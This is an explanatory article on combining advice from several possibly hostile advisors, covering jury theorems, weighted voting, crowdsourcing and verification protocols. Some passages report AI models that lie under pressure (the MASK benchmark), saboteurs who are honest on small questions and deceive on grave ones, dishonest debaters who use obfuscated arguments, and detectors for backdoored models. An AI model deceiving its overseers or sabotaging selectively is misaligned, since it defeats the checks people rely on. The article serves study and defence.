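# Deferring to several advisors when some may be unreliable or adversarial

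## What it means to rely on a pool of advisors

An agent that cannot settle a question by itself can ask several advisors, so that no single mistaken, bribed or compromised advisor decides the outcome. Suppose the agent asks seven advisors whether an action is safe, and each answers yes or no. An honest advisor is right 80% of the time, but some of the seven may be hostile. The agent must combine their answers into one decision without knowing which advisors are hostile or how many.

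The *agent* is the person or system that receives the advice and decides whether to act. An *advisor* is any source of advice, whether a person, a model or an instrument, and the *pool* is the set of advisors that the agent consults on the same question. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns the pool's answers into one answer or action, such as "act if at least four of seven advisors say yes". When the result is not an approval, the agent takes its *default action*, which often means leaving things as they are.

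A *mentor* is an advisor with a stronger role, because a learning agent that chooses to ask it what to do then follows its answer. In Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the mentor can be a human or a known-safe policy, and the safety result relies on a single mentor. *Should I Trust You?*, by Love, Ajoodha and Rosman, describes a robot that looks after a frail patient and takes advice from a panel of nurses, orderlies and other carers, who may contradict one another. The robot can already call for help or dispense medicine, but it has yet to learn which task fits which situation. People now assemble similar panels from AI systems. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, observe that someone who cannot check a model's answer will often ask a second model and then a third.

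*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) gives two standard reasons, drawn from earlier experiments on human advice, to expect several advisors to help. Random errors in independent opinions tend to offset one another, and advisors with different information can correct each other's biases. More advice also brings more disagreement, which can reduce confidence and cause confusion. Even good advisors usually disagree. If all seven advisors in the example are honest and err independently, they all give the right answer on only about 21% of questions. On 42% of questions, there are at least two votes on each side, by the formula that Sasahara and colleagues give for such splits. Disagreement alone is therefore not evidence that any advisor is lying.

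### Random error, shared bias and sabotage

A tired radiologist who overlooks a shadow on one scan makes a random error. The error is unrelated to what the other readers of that scan say, and the next one will occur somewhere else. In the example, seven honest advisors together give an average of 1.4 wrong answers per question, and chance determines which advisors are wrong.

Advisors can also be wrong together because they share a bias. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when AI models missed a multiple-choice question about Colombia's legal system, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5%, and at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. No model had to malfunction or lie for this to happen, because one attractive wrong option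 was enough to mislead many of them at once.

Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba for 17 years while working for US defense intelligence, is an example of sabotage. The Washington Times (2003) reported that she had been in a position to influence US policy as well as pass on secrets. Her colleagues considered her a fine analyst, and the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) shows her receiving a certificate of distinction from George Tenet, then deputy director of central intelligence.

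Research on algorithms that take advice distinguishes noise from malice. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (2026) describes some models in which random noise alters the advice of a trusted source, and others in which the source itself may be adversarial. An *adversarial* advisor, which computer scientists also call *Byzantine*, may say anything, know the truth and collude with other adversarial advisors.

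Sabotage does more damage than noise partly because saboteurs can coordinate. Suppose an agent follows the majority of seven advisors on whether to take an action that is in fact unsafe. Five of the advisors are honest, and each errs independently 20% of the time. If the other two toss coins, the majority wrongly approves the action about 10% of the time. If they are saboteurs who both vote yes, that rises to about 26%. The coin-tossers do less damage because they sometimes both vote no or cancel each other out.

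Unlike an advisor who errs at random, a saboteur can also choose when to give bad advice. Love and colleagues point out that a malicious expert may advise correctly when little is at stake and wrongly when much is. Suppose five of a hundred questions are grave. A saboteur who knows the truth and lies only about those five is right 95% of the time, and so looks more reliable than an honest colleague who is right 80% of the time. The robot of Love and colleagues estimates each expert's reliability from the share of good advice so far. This assumes that an expert is equally likely to be right in every situation, and they acknowledge that this sort of malice breaks the assumption. An expert who is nearly always wrong is much less of a problem, because once the robot has noticed the pattern, it can use the bad advice to learn what to avoid.

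An adversarial advisor may behave in any way, so a guarantee that holds against two adversarial advisors also holds if the two are merely confused. This makes the worst case convenient to study. However, the guarantee does not cover shared bias, because it relies on the other five advisors being honest and accurate, and all seven can hold the same misconception.

### Honesty and accuracy

An honest advisor reports what it believes, but the belief may be false. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying and inaccuracy separately for AI models in *The MASK Benchmark*. A model lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending someone to accept the statement as true. It is inaccurate when its belief is false. Either can occur without the other. An honest advisor in the example is wrong on one question in five, and a saboteur may be extremely well informed. A liar with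 a false belief can also give the right answer by accident.

Ren and colleagues measured accuracy and honesty separately. They put each model in a situation that rewarded a false statement about some fact, then asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms. They took a consistent answer as the model's belief and compared it with what the model had said under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may behave differently, but the result shows that an agent cannot get honest advisors just by choosing knowledgeable ones.

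The test works only if there is a way to find out what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint research agenda, notes that researchers sometimes have no insight into what a model believes, and that honesty then has no operational definition. The agent with seven advisors is usually in this position. Even when it learns that an answer was wrong, it has to guess whether the advisor was mistaken or lying.

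Even an honest advisor may not share the agent's values. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that honest AI systems are not necessarily aligned, because honesty is only one of many desirable values. An advisor may sincerely say that an action is safe while tolerating far more harm than the agent would.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Methods for combining advice assume that the question has a correct answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the mathematics of group judgment requires this answer to be independent of the group's size, deliberation and voting method. Sasahara and colleagues distinguish questions with a ground truth, such as whether two drugs interact, from questions that typically lack one, such as whether a policy is fair, and limit their model to the first kind.

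"Is this action safe?" can be a question about how large the risk is or about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose all seven advisors agree that the action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring somebody, but four find that acceptable and three do not. A majority vote returns "safe", and an agent that believes each advisor is right 80% of the time will attribute the three dissenting votes to error, even though nobody made one. Asking a hundred more advisors would show the agent how common each attitude is among the people it asks, but nothing more about the risk. If the pool had more cautious members, the vote would have returned "unsafe", and the agent would have treated that as fact instead.

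Something similar happens when people label hate speech. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that justified their choice. On 43% of the 950 test posts where the crowdworkers disagreed, they were split only between hateful and offensive. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels on these boundary posts, the marked words overlapped by half or more, and some pairs had marked exactly the same words. This is better explained by a disagreement over where offence turns into hatred than by careless reading, although Muhumuza and colleagues concede that they cannot exclude noise with only three labels per post. A classifier they trained on the majority labels still had an average confidence of 0.71 on the boundary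 posts that it got wrong.

Rules that estimate each advisor's competence can make matters worse. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, note that the usual models of competence treat dissent from the consensus as error. They simulated 150 annotators in two groups, a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, that sincerely disagreed on some items. As the share of such items rose, the usual methods still recovered the majority's opinion but became steadily less accurate about the minority's. A method of this kind would rate the three cautious advisors among the seven as incompetent and give their next warning less weight, even if it concerned a matter of fact.

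The same habit appears in the training of AI systems on human preferences. Halpern (2026) observes in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that conflicting preferences are treated as noisy observations of a common truth. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, describes majority voting as a primary site of demographic discrimination.

None of this entirely rules out moral questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a society can use a standard it constructed for itself, as long as it did so before the vote. Often the trouble is that the question is ambiguous. Voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and those questions can have different answers. The agent can avoid some of this confusion by splitting its question. For example, it can ask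 the pool whether the chance of injury exceeds one in ten thousand, and leave the choice of that threshold to whoever has the authority to set it.

### Safety, liveness and the default action

Computer scientists sort a program's requirements into two classes. *Safety* properties state that bad things do not happen, and *liveness* properties state that good things eventually do. For an agent with a pool of advisors, safety means that no bad action gets approval, and liveness means that good actions do.

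Safety and liveness are each easy to achieve without the other. An agent with seven advisors is perfectly safe if it never acts, but it is also useless. If it acts whenever at least one advisor says yes, good actions will nearly always go ahead, but a single hostile advisor can push through any bad one. If it acts only when all seven say yes, a bad action needs seven wrong votes, but a single hostile advisor can block everything. A hostile advisor therefore threatens safety under the first rule and liveness under the second, so calling a rule "robust" means little without saying which of the two it protects.

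An agent *abstains* when it gives no answer and falls back on its default action. Abstaining is safe only if the default action is harmless, which most guarantees assume. Waiting for approval did harm, for example, when a power cut darkened traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's robotaxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the Saturday of the outage, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that hundreds of cars could freeze in the same way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

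### What the agent has to know about its pool

The guarantee an agent can have depends first on *feedback*, meaning what it later learns about whether the advice was right. The care robot of Love and colleagues receives a reward after every action and can check the panel's advice against its own experience. With such feedback, an agent can aim for low regret, that is, a total loss not much above that of the best single advisor in hindsight. Sasahara and colleagues describe a user who sees only the verdicts and so cannot tell seven advisors who are all right from seven who are all wrong. Many agents fall between these two cases, because they may learn whether an action was safe if they take it, but usually won't if they decline.

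It also matters whether the advisors' errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examine a pool of two AI models judging the same claims. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both accept 0.5% of false claims when their errors are independent. If the first model also accepts every false claim the second accepts, the figure is 5%. This is ten times higher, though neither model's accuracy has changed, and an agent that sees only that the models agree cannot tell which case it is in. Keeping advisors from talking to one another does not guarantee that their errors are independent, because they may have read the same misleading report.

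The agent's options also depend on how many advisors are honest. If it has good reason to believe that at most two of the seven are hostile, it can look for a rule that works whichever two they are. If four are hostile and work together, they can outvote the honest three and decide every answer under a majority rule. The agent can seldom count the hostile advisors directly, so it usually has to assume a number, and its confidence in the guarantee should depend on the evidence for that assumption.

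## How many advisors must be honest

The fewer honest advisors an agent assumes it has, the more likely the assumption is to be true, but the less the agent can do with it. "Trust Models", an essay by Vitalik Buterin, gives a well-known classification of such assumptions. It appears in *Proof of Stake*, a book about blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain without a central operator. For any such system, Buterin asks how many people have to behave as expected, and out of how many.

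In an "X of N" system, X of the N participants must be honest. A system with a single operator is "1 of 1", and so is an agent with a single mentor. An "N of N" system needs every participant to be honest. Most blockchains are "N/2 of N", because they need an honest majority. In a "1 of N" system one honest participant is enough, and in a "0 of N" system the users check everything themselves. The number can differ for safety and liveness. In a two-person payment channel, either person can freeze the other's money for a while, but stealing it takes a majority of the whole blockchain.

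The table below applies a similar scale to the seven advisors. The last column gives the chance that each assumption holds if every advisor independently has a 70% chance of being honest.

| Assumption | Honest advisors out of seven | What the agent can do | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are honest | 7 | Follow the majority, with only honest error to fear | 8% |
| More than two thirds | 5 or more | Follow the majority, or let the advisors agree on an answer by exchanging messages | 65% |
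| A majority | 4 or more | Follow the majority, if honest advisors seldom err | 87% |
| A known fraction α below one half | 2 or more, for example | Narrow the answers to a short list and choose from it with a few checks | 99.6% |
| At least one | 1 or more | Find the right answer, if it can check disputed claims or learns over time whose advice was good | 99.98% |
| None | 0 or more | Rely on what it can check itself | 100% |

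A majority vote can be unreliable even when most advisors are honest, because honest advisors also err. Suppose the hostile advisors in the example always vote for the wrong answer. The majority is right about 97% of the time if all seven advisors are honest, 90% if one is hostile, 74% if two are, and only 41% if three are, because all four honest advisors then have to be right.

Buterin considers relying on one honest party out of N ("1 of N") much closer to relying on none ("0 of N") than to relying on an honest majority, because a user whose current provider turns bad can switch to another. Switching works on a blockchain because anyone can produce and check evidence that a record is invalid. But an agent with several advisors often cannot tell which one to stop listening to.

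### Two stories that fit the same reports

Suppose only three of the seven advisors are honest, and the agent asks all seven about a hundred actions. Three of the four saboteurs agree on a false list of which actions are safe, covering all hundred. Each answers from this list but departs from it at random on 20% of the questions, just as an honest advisor would if the list were true. The fourth saboteur tosses a coin for every answer.

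In a second possible world, the saboteurs' story is true. The three advisors who tell it are honest, and the three who were honest in the first world are saboteurs telling a false story. Every possible set of 700 answers is as probable in one world as in the other, so any rule the agent applies to the answers will pick a given story equally often in both. A rule that picks the true story 90% of the time in the first world will pick that same story 90% of the time in the second, where it is false. No rule can be right more than half the time in both worlds. Asking about another thousand actions would not help, because the saboteurs can extend their story to cover them.

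The saboteurs don't need to know the truth, as long as their answers are plausible. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes dishonest raters who copy the ratings of the reliable ones but shuffle which item receives which rating. The shuffled list has as many high and low ratings as the real one, so knowing roughly how many actions are dangerous doesn't help an agent spot the fake. The same can happen with numerical data. In an example from *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016), half the data are real, and the fake half have the same distribution except for a very different average.

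The argument fails with four honest advisors. The three saboteurs can still tell a consistent story, but if it were true, only three advisors would be honest, which contradicts the agent's assumption that at least four are. The agent can also break the symmetry with information from outside the reports.

### Checking a few answers

The agent can break the tie by finding out a few of the answers for itself. Suppose the saboteurs' story is the exact opposite of the truth. Two honest advisors then agree on 68% of the questions, while an honest advisor and a saboteur agree on only 32%, so the agent can sort the advisors into the two trios by comparing their answers to a hundred questions. It then picks a question on which the two trios' majorities disagree and works out the answer itself. The trio whose majority was right is the honest one about 99% of the time.

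Steinhardt and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for crowdsourcing. In the simplest version, *n* workers rate *n* items for a manager, and each item has a true quality between 0 and 1. A fraction α of the workers are reliable, meaning their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The other workers may collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The manager wants to find the best fraction β of the items and will accept a selection whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best. The manager has no test questions with known answers beforehand but can rate a few items personally.

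Reliable workers roughly agree about which items are best, so they should form one large cluster that contains at least a fraction α of the pool. At most 1/α clusters of this size can exist without overlapping, so if α is 0.3, there can be at most three. The manager compares each large cluster's ratings with their own and keeps the cluster that matches best.

The clusters are hard to find because each worker rates so few items that two workers almost never rate the same one. Steinhardt and colleagues treat the ratings as a large table with most entries missing. Reliable workers would have nearly identical rows if the table were complete, so the algorithm fills it in such that the rows follow only a few distinct patterns. It also makes every worker select the same number of top items. Otherwise, a spammer who gave half the items the highest rating would have more influence than an honest worker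 who gave it to only the best tenth.

The method succeeds with 99% probability if each worker rates on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) items and the manager rates about 1/(βε²), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Neither number grows with *n*. The manager's number doesn't because the number of large clusters depends only on α, and the manager's own ratings can be reused to test every cluster. The precision of a random sample also depends on its size and hardly at all on the length of the list, which is why pollsters do not need many more respondents in a large country than in a small one. The manager rates items only after the workers have submitted their ratings, so the saboteurs cannot adapt to the manager's choices.

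Each worker must rate far more items than the manager. Suppose the manager wants the best half of the items and tolerates an ε of 0.1, and 40% of the workers are reliable. With the constants set to one, the manager rates about 200 items and each worker more than 300,000. Halving the reliable fraction multiplies the workers' load by eight but barely affects the manager's. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the workers' bound can probably be improved, whereas the manager's is close to the best possible. In its present form, the theorem applies to enormous pools, and only the idea behind it is useful for seven advisors and a hundred questions.

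The guarantee also concerns average quality. If a hostile cluster is wrong about five grave actions out of a hundred and right about the rest, its average is excellent, and a random sample of ten actions misses all five about 58% of the time. An agent that worries about rare disasters should focus its checks on grave questions on which the clusters disagree.

### Short lists of answers

An agent that cannot check anything may still be able to narrow down the possibilities. In *list-decodable learning*, which Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008, the algorithm returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate. Charikar and colleagues showed that this is possible for a wide range of estimation problems even when most of the data are adversarial. Adversarial data that resemble the honest data can shift the answer only a little, while data that differ a lot form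 a separate cluster with its own answer on the list.

The best answer on the list becomes less accurate as honest data become rarer. When an algorithm estimates an average, its error grows in proportion to 1/√α, where α is the honest share of the data, so the error roughly doubles if that share drops from 40% to 10%. Charikar and colleagues also calculated that an agent choosing among *m* candidates on the list needs a number of trustworthy data points on the order of the logarithm of *m*. A good check can eliminate a large part of the list at once, so eight candidates might take three checks.

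A list of answers that includes the accurate one can be enough for an agent with a safe default action. If every answer on the list implies that a proposed action is safe, so does the accurate one, and the agent can go ahead. If the answers conflict, the agent can take the default action instead. Saboteurs can then block good actions by getting a false warning onto the list, but they cannot get a bad action approved.

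Meister and Valiant (2017) showed in *A Data Prism* that a small honest share can be enough if the agent can verify some answers. Suppose each worker answers ten yes-or-no questions from a long list. Ten questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers. If more than one worker in 1,024 is honest and never errs, the true pattern for any set of ten questions makes up more than 1/1,024 of the answers to that set, whatever the other workers do. The agent can therefore discard every pattern with a smaller share. Once it has done this for every set of ten, only a limited number of substantially different ways to answer the whole list remain, and a fixed number of verified answers is enough to choose among them.

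If honest workers are right 80% of the time, as in the example, the threshold rises to about one in 110. At the threshold, the hostile workers can make every pattern equally common, so the data contain no information. For a hundred questions, the method needs a number of workers on the order of a hundred to the tenth power, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. The result therefore shows only that the problem can be solved in principle when a tiny minority is honest.

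### Checking one disputed step

A single honest advisor is enough if the agent can narrow the advisors' disagreement to something small enough to check. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how to do this for computer programs. A client with a slow computer pays two servers to run a long program. If both return the same result, the client accepts it. If the results differ, at least one server must have gone wrong, and the client searches for where.

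Suppose the program has a million steps. The client asks both servers for the state of the computer's memory after step 500,000. If the states match, the servers diverged in the second half. Otherwise, they diverged in the first. The client does the same with the half where they diverged, and keeps halving until one step remains. Twenty halvings are enough to reduce a million steps to one. The servers agree on the state before this step but not after it, so the client carries out the step itself to see which server is wrong.

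Each time, the servers send a hash of their memory, which is a short fingerprint of the data, rather than the whole memory. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, so sending it commits a server to one claim about what its memory held, which it cannot change once it sees where the search is heading.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) extends the procedure to larger pools by holding a tournament. With seven servers, the client resolves at most six disputes. One honest server defeats six dishonest ones even if they all return the same wrong result, which would have won a majority vote. If all seven are dishonest, the client accepts a wrong result. It may expose some of them if their results differ, but if they all agree, it has no dispute to investigate.

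Arun and colleagues built their system for training and running AI models. Two honest computers can get slightly different results from the same program, because computers round numbers, which makes the total depend slightly on the order of addition, and different chips add in different orders. Without a remedy, the procedure would wrongly find an honest server at fault. Their software therefore forces every machine to use the same order, which made both training and running a small language model about 60% slower on one type of chip. The client's total cost, including both servers, is less than ten times the cost of running the program once. Cryptographic proofs would let the client trust a single server, but they cost at least 10,000 times as much as running the program.

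Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, apply the idea to a question closer to ordinary advice, namely which of two AI models makes better predictions. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact, and finding out the truth about a single case takes an expensive experiment. The researcher has two advisors, one of them honest, who can find out what the models predict and what is true. In the simplest version, the researcher chooses some proteins at random and asks both advisors for these facts. If the advisors disagree about any value, the researcher checks one such value and believes the advisor who reported it correctly about all the rest, so one experiment can be enough.

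More elaborate versions can tell apart two nearly perfect models. The models may disagree so rarely that a random sample would miss the disagreements, so the advisors have to help find them. In general, the advisors' work grows exponentially with the size of the models' input. Canetti and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, that no general method can avoid this exponential growth if it has to work however small the difference between the models is.

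### Advice without a disputed step

In these protocols, an honest advisor follows fixed instructions and makes no mistakes, so a single wrong value proves that an advisor is dishonest. In the example, however, honest advisors are wrong on one question in five, so an agent that dismissed every advisor it caught in an error would soon dismiss them all, including the honest ones.

Advisors also don't reach most advice through a shared sequence of steps. Two engineers may disagree about whether a bridge is safe because one trusts a load test and the other remembers a similar bridge that collapsed. They never shared a line of reasoning, so there is no step where they diverged. Even when they can identify the question behind their disagreement, it may be another one the agent can't judge, such as how quickly a crack will grow.

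A dishonest advisor can make a false argument that an honest one can't feasibly refute. This happens in AI debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes *obfuscated arguments*, in which a debater breaks an easy question into many hard subclaims. The opponent may know that one of them is false and still be unable to find it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that would take an honest one exponentially long to refute. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent gives each subclaim a probability instead of locating the false one. This reduces the problem, but an honest argument is sure to succeed only if it satisfies an additional condition called stability.

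An agent can make some advice partly checkable by asking the advisors which facts they disagree about. One of the engineers, for example, may have misread the date of the last inspection. Looking up the date settles that point, though the engineers may still disagree about the bridge.

### Evidence about the pool

The advisors' answers alone do not reveal how many of them are honest, so the agent needs other evidence, such as who selected the advisors, who pays them and what it has been able to check. Arbitrum's *Trust-efficient design*, a guide for people who build blockchain systems, recommends accepting a trust assumption only if it brings enough value to justify the added risk. One of its examples is the assumption that at least seven of a committee's ten members are honest.

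The percentages in the table apply only if each advisor is honest or hostile independently of the others. If all seven are copies of one AI model, anyone who corrupts that model corrupts all seven. With a 70% chance that the model is honest, the chance of at least one honest advisor falls from 99.98% to 70%, and asking more copies does not raise it. An adversary who can add advisors to the pool can outnumber the honest ones by creating a few new accounts, so some online voting systems try to verify that each account belongs to a different person.

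Buterin argues that an honest-majority system becomes more valuable as it grows, as long as power within it is widely spread. But his analysis of bribery shows that a larger pool can also be cheaper to corrupt. Suppose a bad decision would cost each voter $1,000, and each vote has a 1% chance of deciding the outcome. A selfish voter loses only $10 on average by voting for it, and will accept any larger bribe. As the pool grows, each vote becomes less likely to be decisive, so the necessary bribe shrinks. Buterin thinks community spirit is one reason open bribery has been rare so far, and he expects this protection to weaken.

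An agent that can check some answers can discover that it has assumed too many advisors are reliable. If it assumed that 40% are, but no group of that size does well on the questions it has checked, then either fewer are honest or the honest ones are less accurate than it thought. A good result is weaker evidence, because a saboteur waiting for a high-stakes question will pass every check until then.

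## Majority voting and the Condorcet jury theorem

The simplest aggregation rule is to follow the majority. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about when this works. *Thirteen theorems in search of the truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) lists its premises. The question has two possible answers, exactly one of which is correct, and both are equally likely to be correct before the vote. The voters choose independently, they all have the same accuracy *p*, and the group follows a simple majority. Under these premises, if *p* is above one half, the majority of an odd number of voters becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching 100%.

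To calculate the majority's accuracy, one adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes in which more than half of the *n* advisors are right. The probability that a particular set of *k* advisors is right and everyone else is wrong is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and there are C(n, k) ways to choose the set. For odd *n*, the majority's accuracy is therefore

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (n + 1)/2 to *n*.

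If seven honest advisors are each right 80% of the time, exactly four are right on 11.5% of questions, five on 27.5%, six on 36.7% and all seven on 21.0%. The majority is therefore right on 96.7% of questions.

### Why larger pools do better

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020) give a short proof in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. Two new advisors can change the outcome only if the existing margin is a single vote. Suppose a pool grows from five to seven. The original five split 3–2 in favour of the right answer on 20.5% of questions, and the new advisors overturn this result if both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. The five split 3–2 in favour of the wrong answer on only 5.1% of questions, but the new advisors are both right 64% of the time. They therefore change 0.8% of all results from right to wrong and 3.3% from wrong to right, which raises the majority's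 accuracy from 94.2% to 96.7%. The same calculation gives a net gain for any *p* above one half.

The majority's accuracy approaches 100% because, by the law of large numbers, the share of right votes settles near *p* as the pool grows, and so becomes very unlikely to fall below one half. *Odds Law* (2026) bounds the probability of a wrong majority at e^(−2n(p − ½)²). If each advisor is right 80% of the time, every 13 additional advisors reduce this bound about tenfold. At 60%, it takes about 115. Advisors who are right 51% of the time also satisfy the theorem, but it takes about 6,800 of them to make the majority right 95% of the time.

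The theorem treats each advisor's accuracy as fixed, but when advisors share a time budget, adding more of them may leave each with less time to study the question. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different*, consider advisors whose accuracy starts at one half and rises in proportion to the time they spend. Suppose one advisor with the whole budget would reach 80% accuracy. Three advisors with a third of the time each reach 60%, and their majority is right 65% of the time. Seven advisors with a seventh of the time each reach 54%, and their majority is right 59% of the time. In this model, three advisors can beat one only if each advisor's accuracy rises more than twice as fast as a lone advisor's would, perhaps because they divide up the fact-finding.

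### Adding hostile voters

*Consensus learning* (2024) observes that methods that combine several AI models implicitly assume the models are honest. A saboteur who knows the truth does the most damage to a majority vote by always voting for the wrong answer. With *f* saboteurs in a pool of seven, the majority is right only if at least four of the 7 − *f* honest advisors are right. This is why accuracy falls to 90%, 74% and 41% with one, two and three saboteurs, as described earlier. With two or more, the agent would do better to ask a single advisor it knew to be honest.

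Whether a larger pool would help depends on the share of saboteurs, γ. Honest advisors make up the remaining 1 − γ and are right with probability *p*, so the share of right votes settles near (1 − γ)p. The majority of a large pool is reliable if

(1 − γ)p > 1/2, or equivalently γ < 1 − 1/(2p).

For advisors with an accuracy of 80%, the limit is 37.5%. It rises to 50% if honest advisors never err and falls to 16.7% if they are right only 60% of the time. Two saboteurs in seven are below the 37.5% limit and three are above it, so adding advisors in the same proportions has opposite effects in the two cases:

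| Saboteurs | Majority of 7 right | Majority of 21 right | Majority of 35 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 99.9% | 99.997% |
| One in seven | 90.1% | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Two in seven | 73.7% | 83.6% | 89.1% |
| Three in seven | 41.0% | 27.5% | 20.6% |

The condition is a special case of a theorem that Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) proved in *Proving a distribution-free generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. For a large pool of independent voters, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if the voters' average accuracy is above 50%, and 0% if it is below. The theorem also covers saboteurs who always vote wrong, since they count as voters with 0% accuracy.

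Average accuracy is a less reliable guide to the majority's accuracy in small pools. Three honest advisors and two saboteurs have an average accuracy of 48%, but their majority is right 51.2% of the time, because that is how often all three honest advisors are right. A majority can also do worse than the average. In an example from Owen and colleagues, one voter is always right and two are each right 28% of the time. Their average is 52%, but their majority is right only 48.2% of the time. Arrhenius and Markström's statement that a pool of unequal voters does at least as well as a pool of equal voters with the same average, if that average is above one half, therefore does not always hold for small pools.

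*Designing Stable Elections* (2020), a survey of voting methods, shows that majority voting is the most stable method when an adversary corrupts votes, meaning that no other method makes the outcome harder to corrupt.

### When accuracy is below one half

If every advisor's accuracy is below one half, larger pools do worse. At an accuracy of 40%, the majority of seven advisors is right 29% of the time, the majority of 21 about 17% and the majority of 101 about 2%. Advisors can be this inaccurate without being dishonest. In *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes on a blockchain, appeals to larger panels raise the cost of corrupting a verdict. They also make the verdict more accurate if jurors are independent and right more than half the time. If jurors are usually wrong, however, a larger panel makes a wrong verdict more likely.

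Advisors with a good average record can still be mostly wrong on a particular kind of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of trials in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying. Suppose honest advisors are right 90% of the time on seven questions out of eight, and only 10% of the time on the eighth, where the evidence is misleading. Their overall accuracy is 80%, but a majority of seven is right on 87.3% of questions, rather than the 96.7% it would reach if each advisor were 80% accurate on every question. No pool of such advisors, however large, can exceed 87.5%, because adding advisors makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions.

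Romaniega Sancho (2021) proved in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that if voters' accuracies vary at random around an average of one half, the majority's accuracy almost surely fails to approach 100% as the group grows. This assumption represents an agent that knows nothing about its voters. An agent therefore needs some evidence that its advisors are better than a coin toss before it relies on the theorem.

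### Advisors of unequal accuracy

An agent that knows how accurate each advisor is can do better than count votes equally. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the best rule gives each advisor the weight

w = log(p/(1 − p))

and follows the side with the greater total weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out the conditions. The advisors must err independently, the agent must know their true accuracies, and both answers must be equally likely beforehand.

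The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. An advisor with 80% accuracy is four times as likely to say "safe" about a safe action as about an unsafe one, so a "safe" vote multiplies the odds that the action is safe by four. An opposing vote from an equally accurate advisor divides the odds by four. Because the advisors err independently, the agent can multiply these factors, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights.

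Suppose one of seven advisors has an accuracy of 95% and the other six have 60%. The strong advisor's vote gives odds of 19 to 1 in favor of its answer, and each weak advisor's vote gives odds of 1.5 to 1. If all six weak advisors disagree with the strong one, their combined odds are 1.5⁶, or about 11.4 to 1, so the strong advisor is still right about 63% of the time. The agent should therefore follow the strong advisor on every question, which gives an accuracy of 95%, compared with 81% for a simple majority.

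Weak advisors are still useful when the strong ones disagree. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, examine a group with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either of the best two alone, while the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. It follows the best two when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't. With only two advisors, nobody can break a tie, and *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that the optimal rule is then exactly as accurate as the better advisor alone.

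An advisor's weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its influence also depends on the other advisors in the group. In a group with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the best advisor outweighs the other two combined and should decide alone. If the weakest advisor's accuracy rises to 65%, any two advisors outweigh the third, and a simple majority becomes optimal.

The weight is negative for an advisor who is right less than half the time, so the agent should count its vote for the other side. Romaniega Sancho regards reversing votes as problematic in real life and studies weights that never fall below one and track competence with some error. With such weights, the majority can still reach the right answer under almost any pattern of incompetence, as long as the weights favour competent advisors strongly enough. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes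 a practical use of weighting, with detectors that judge whether someone has hidden malicious behaviour in an AI model. Because the detectors differ in accuracy, the project combined their confidence scores using linear regression instead of counting their votes equally.

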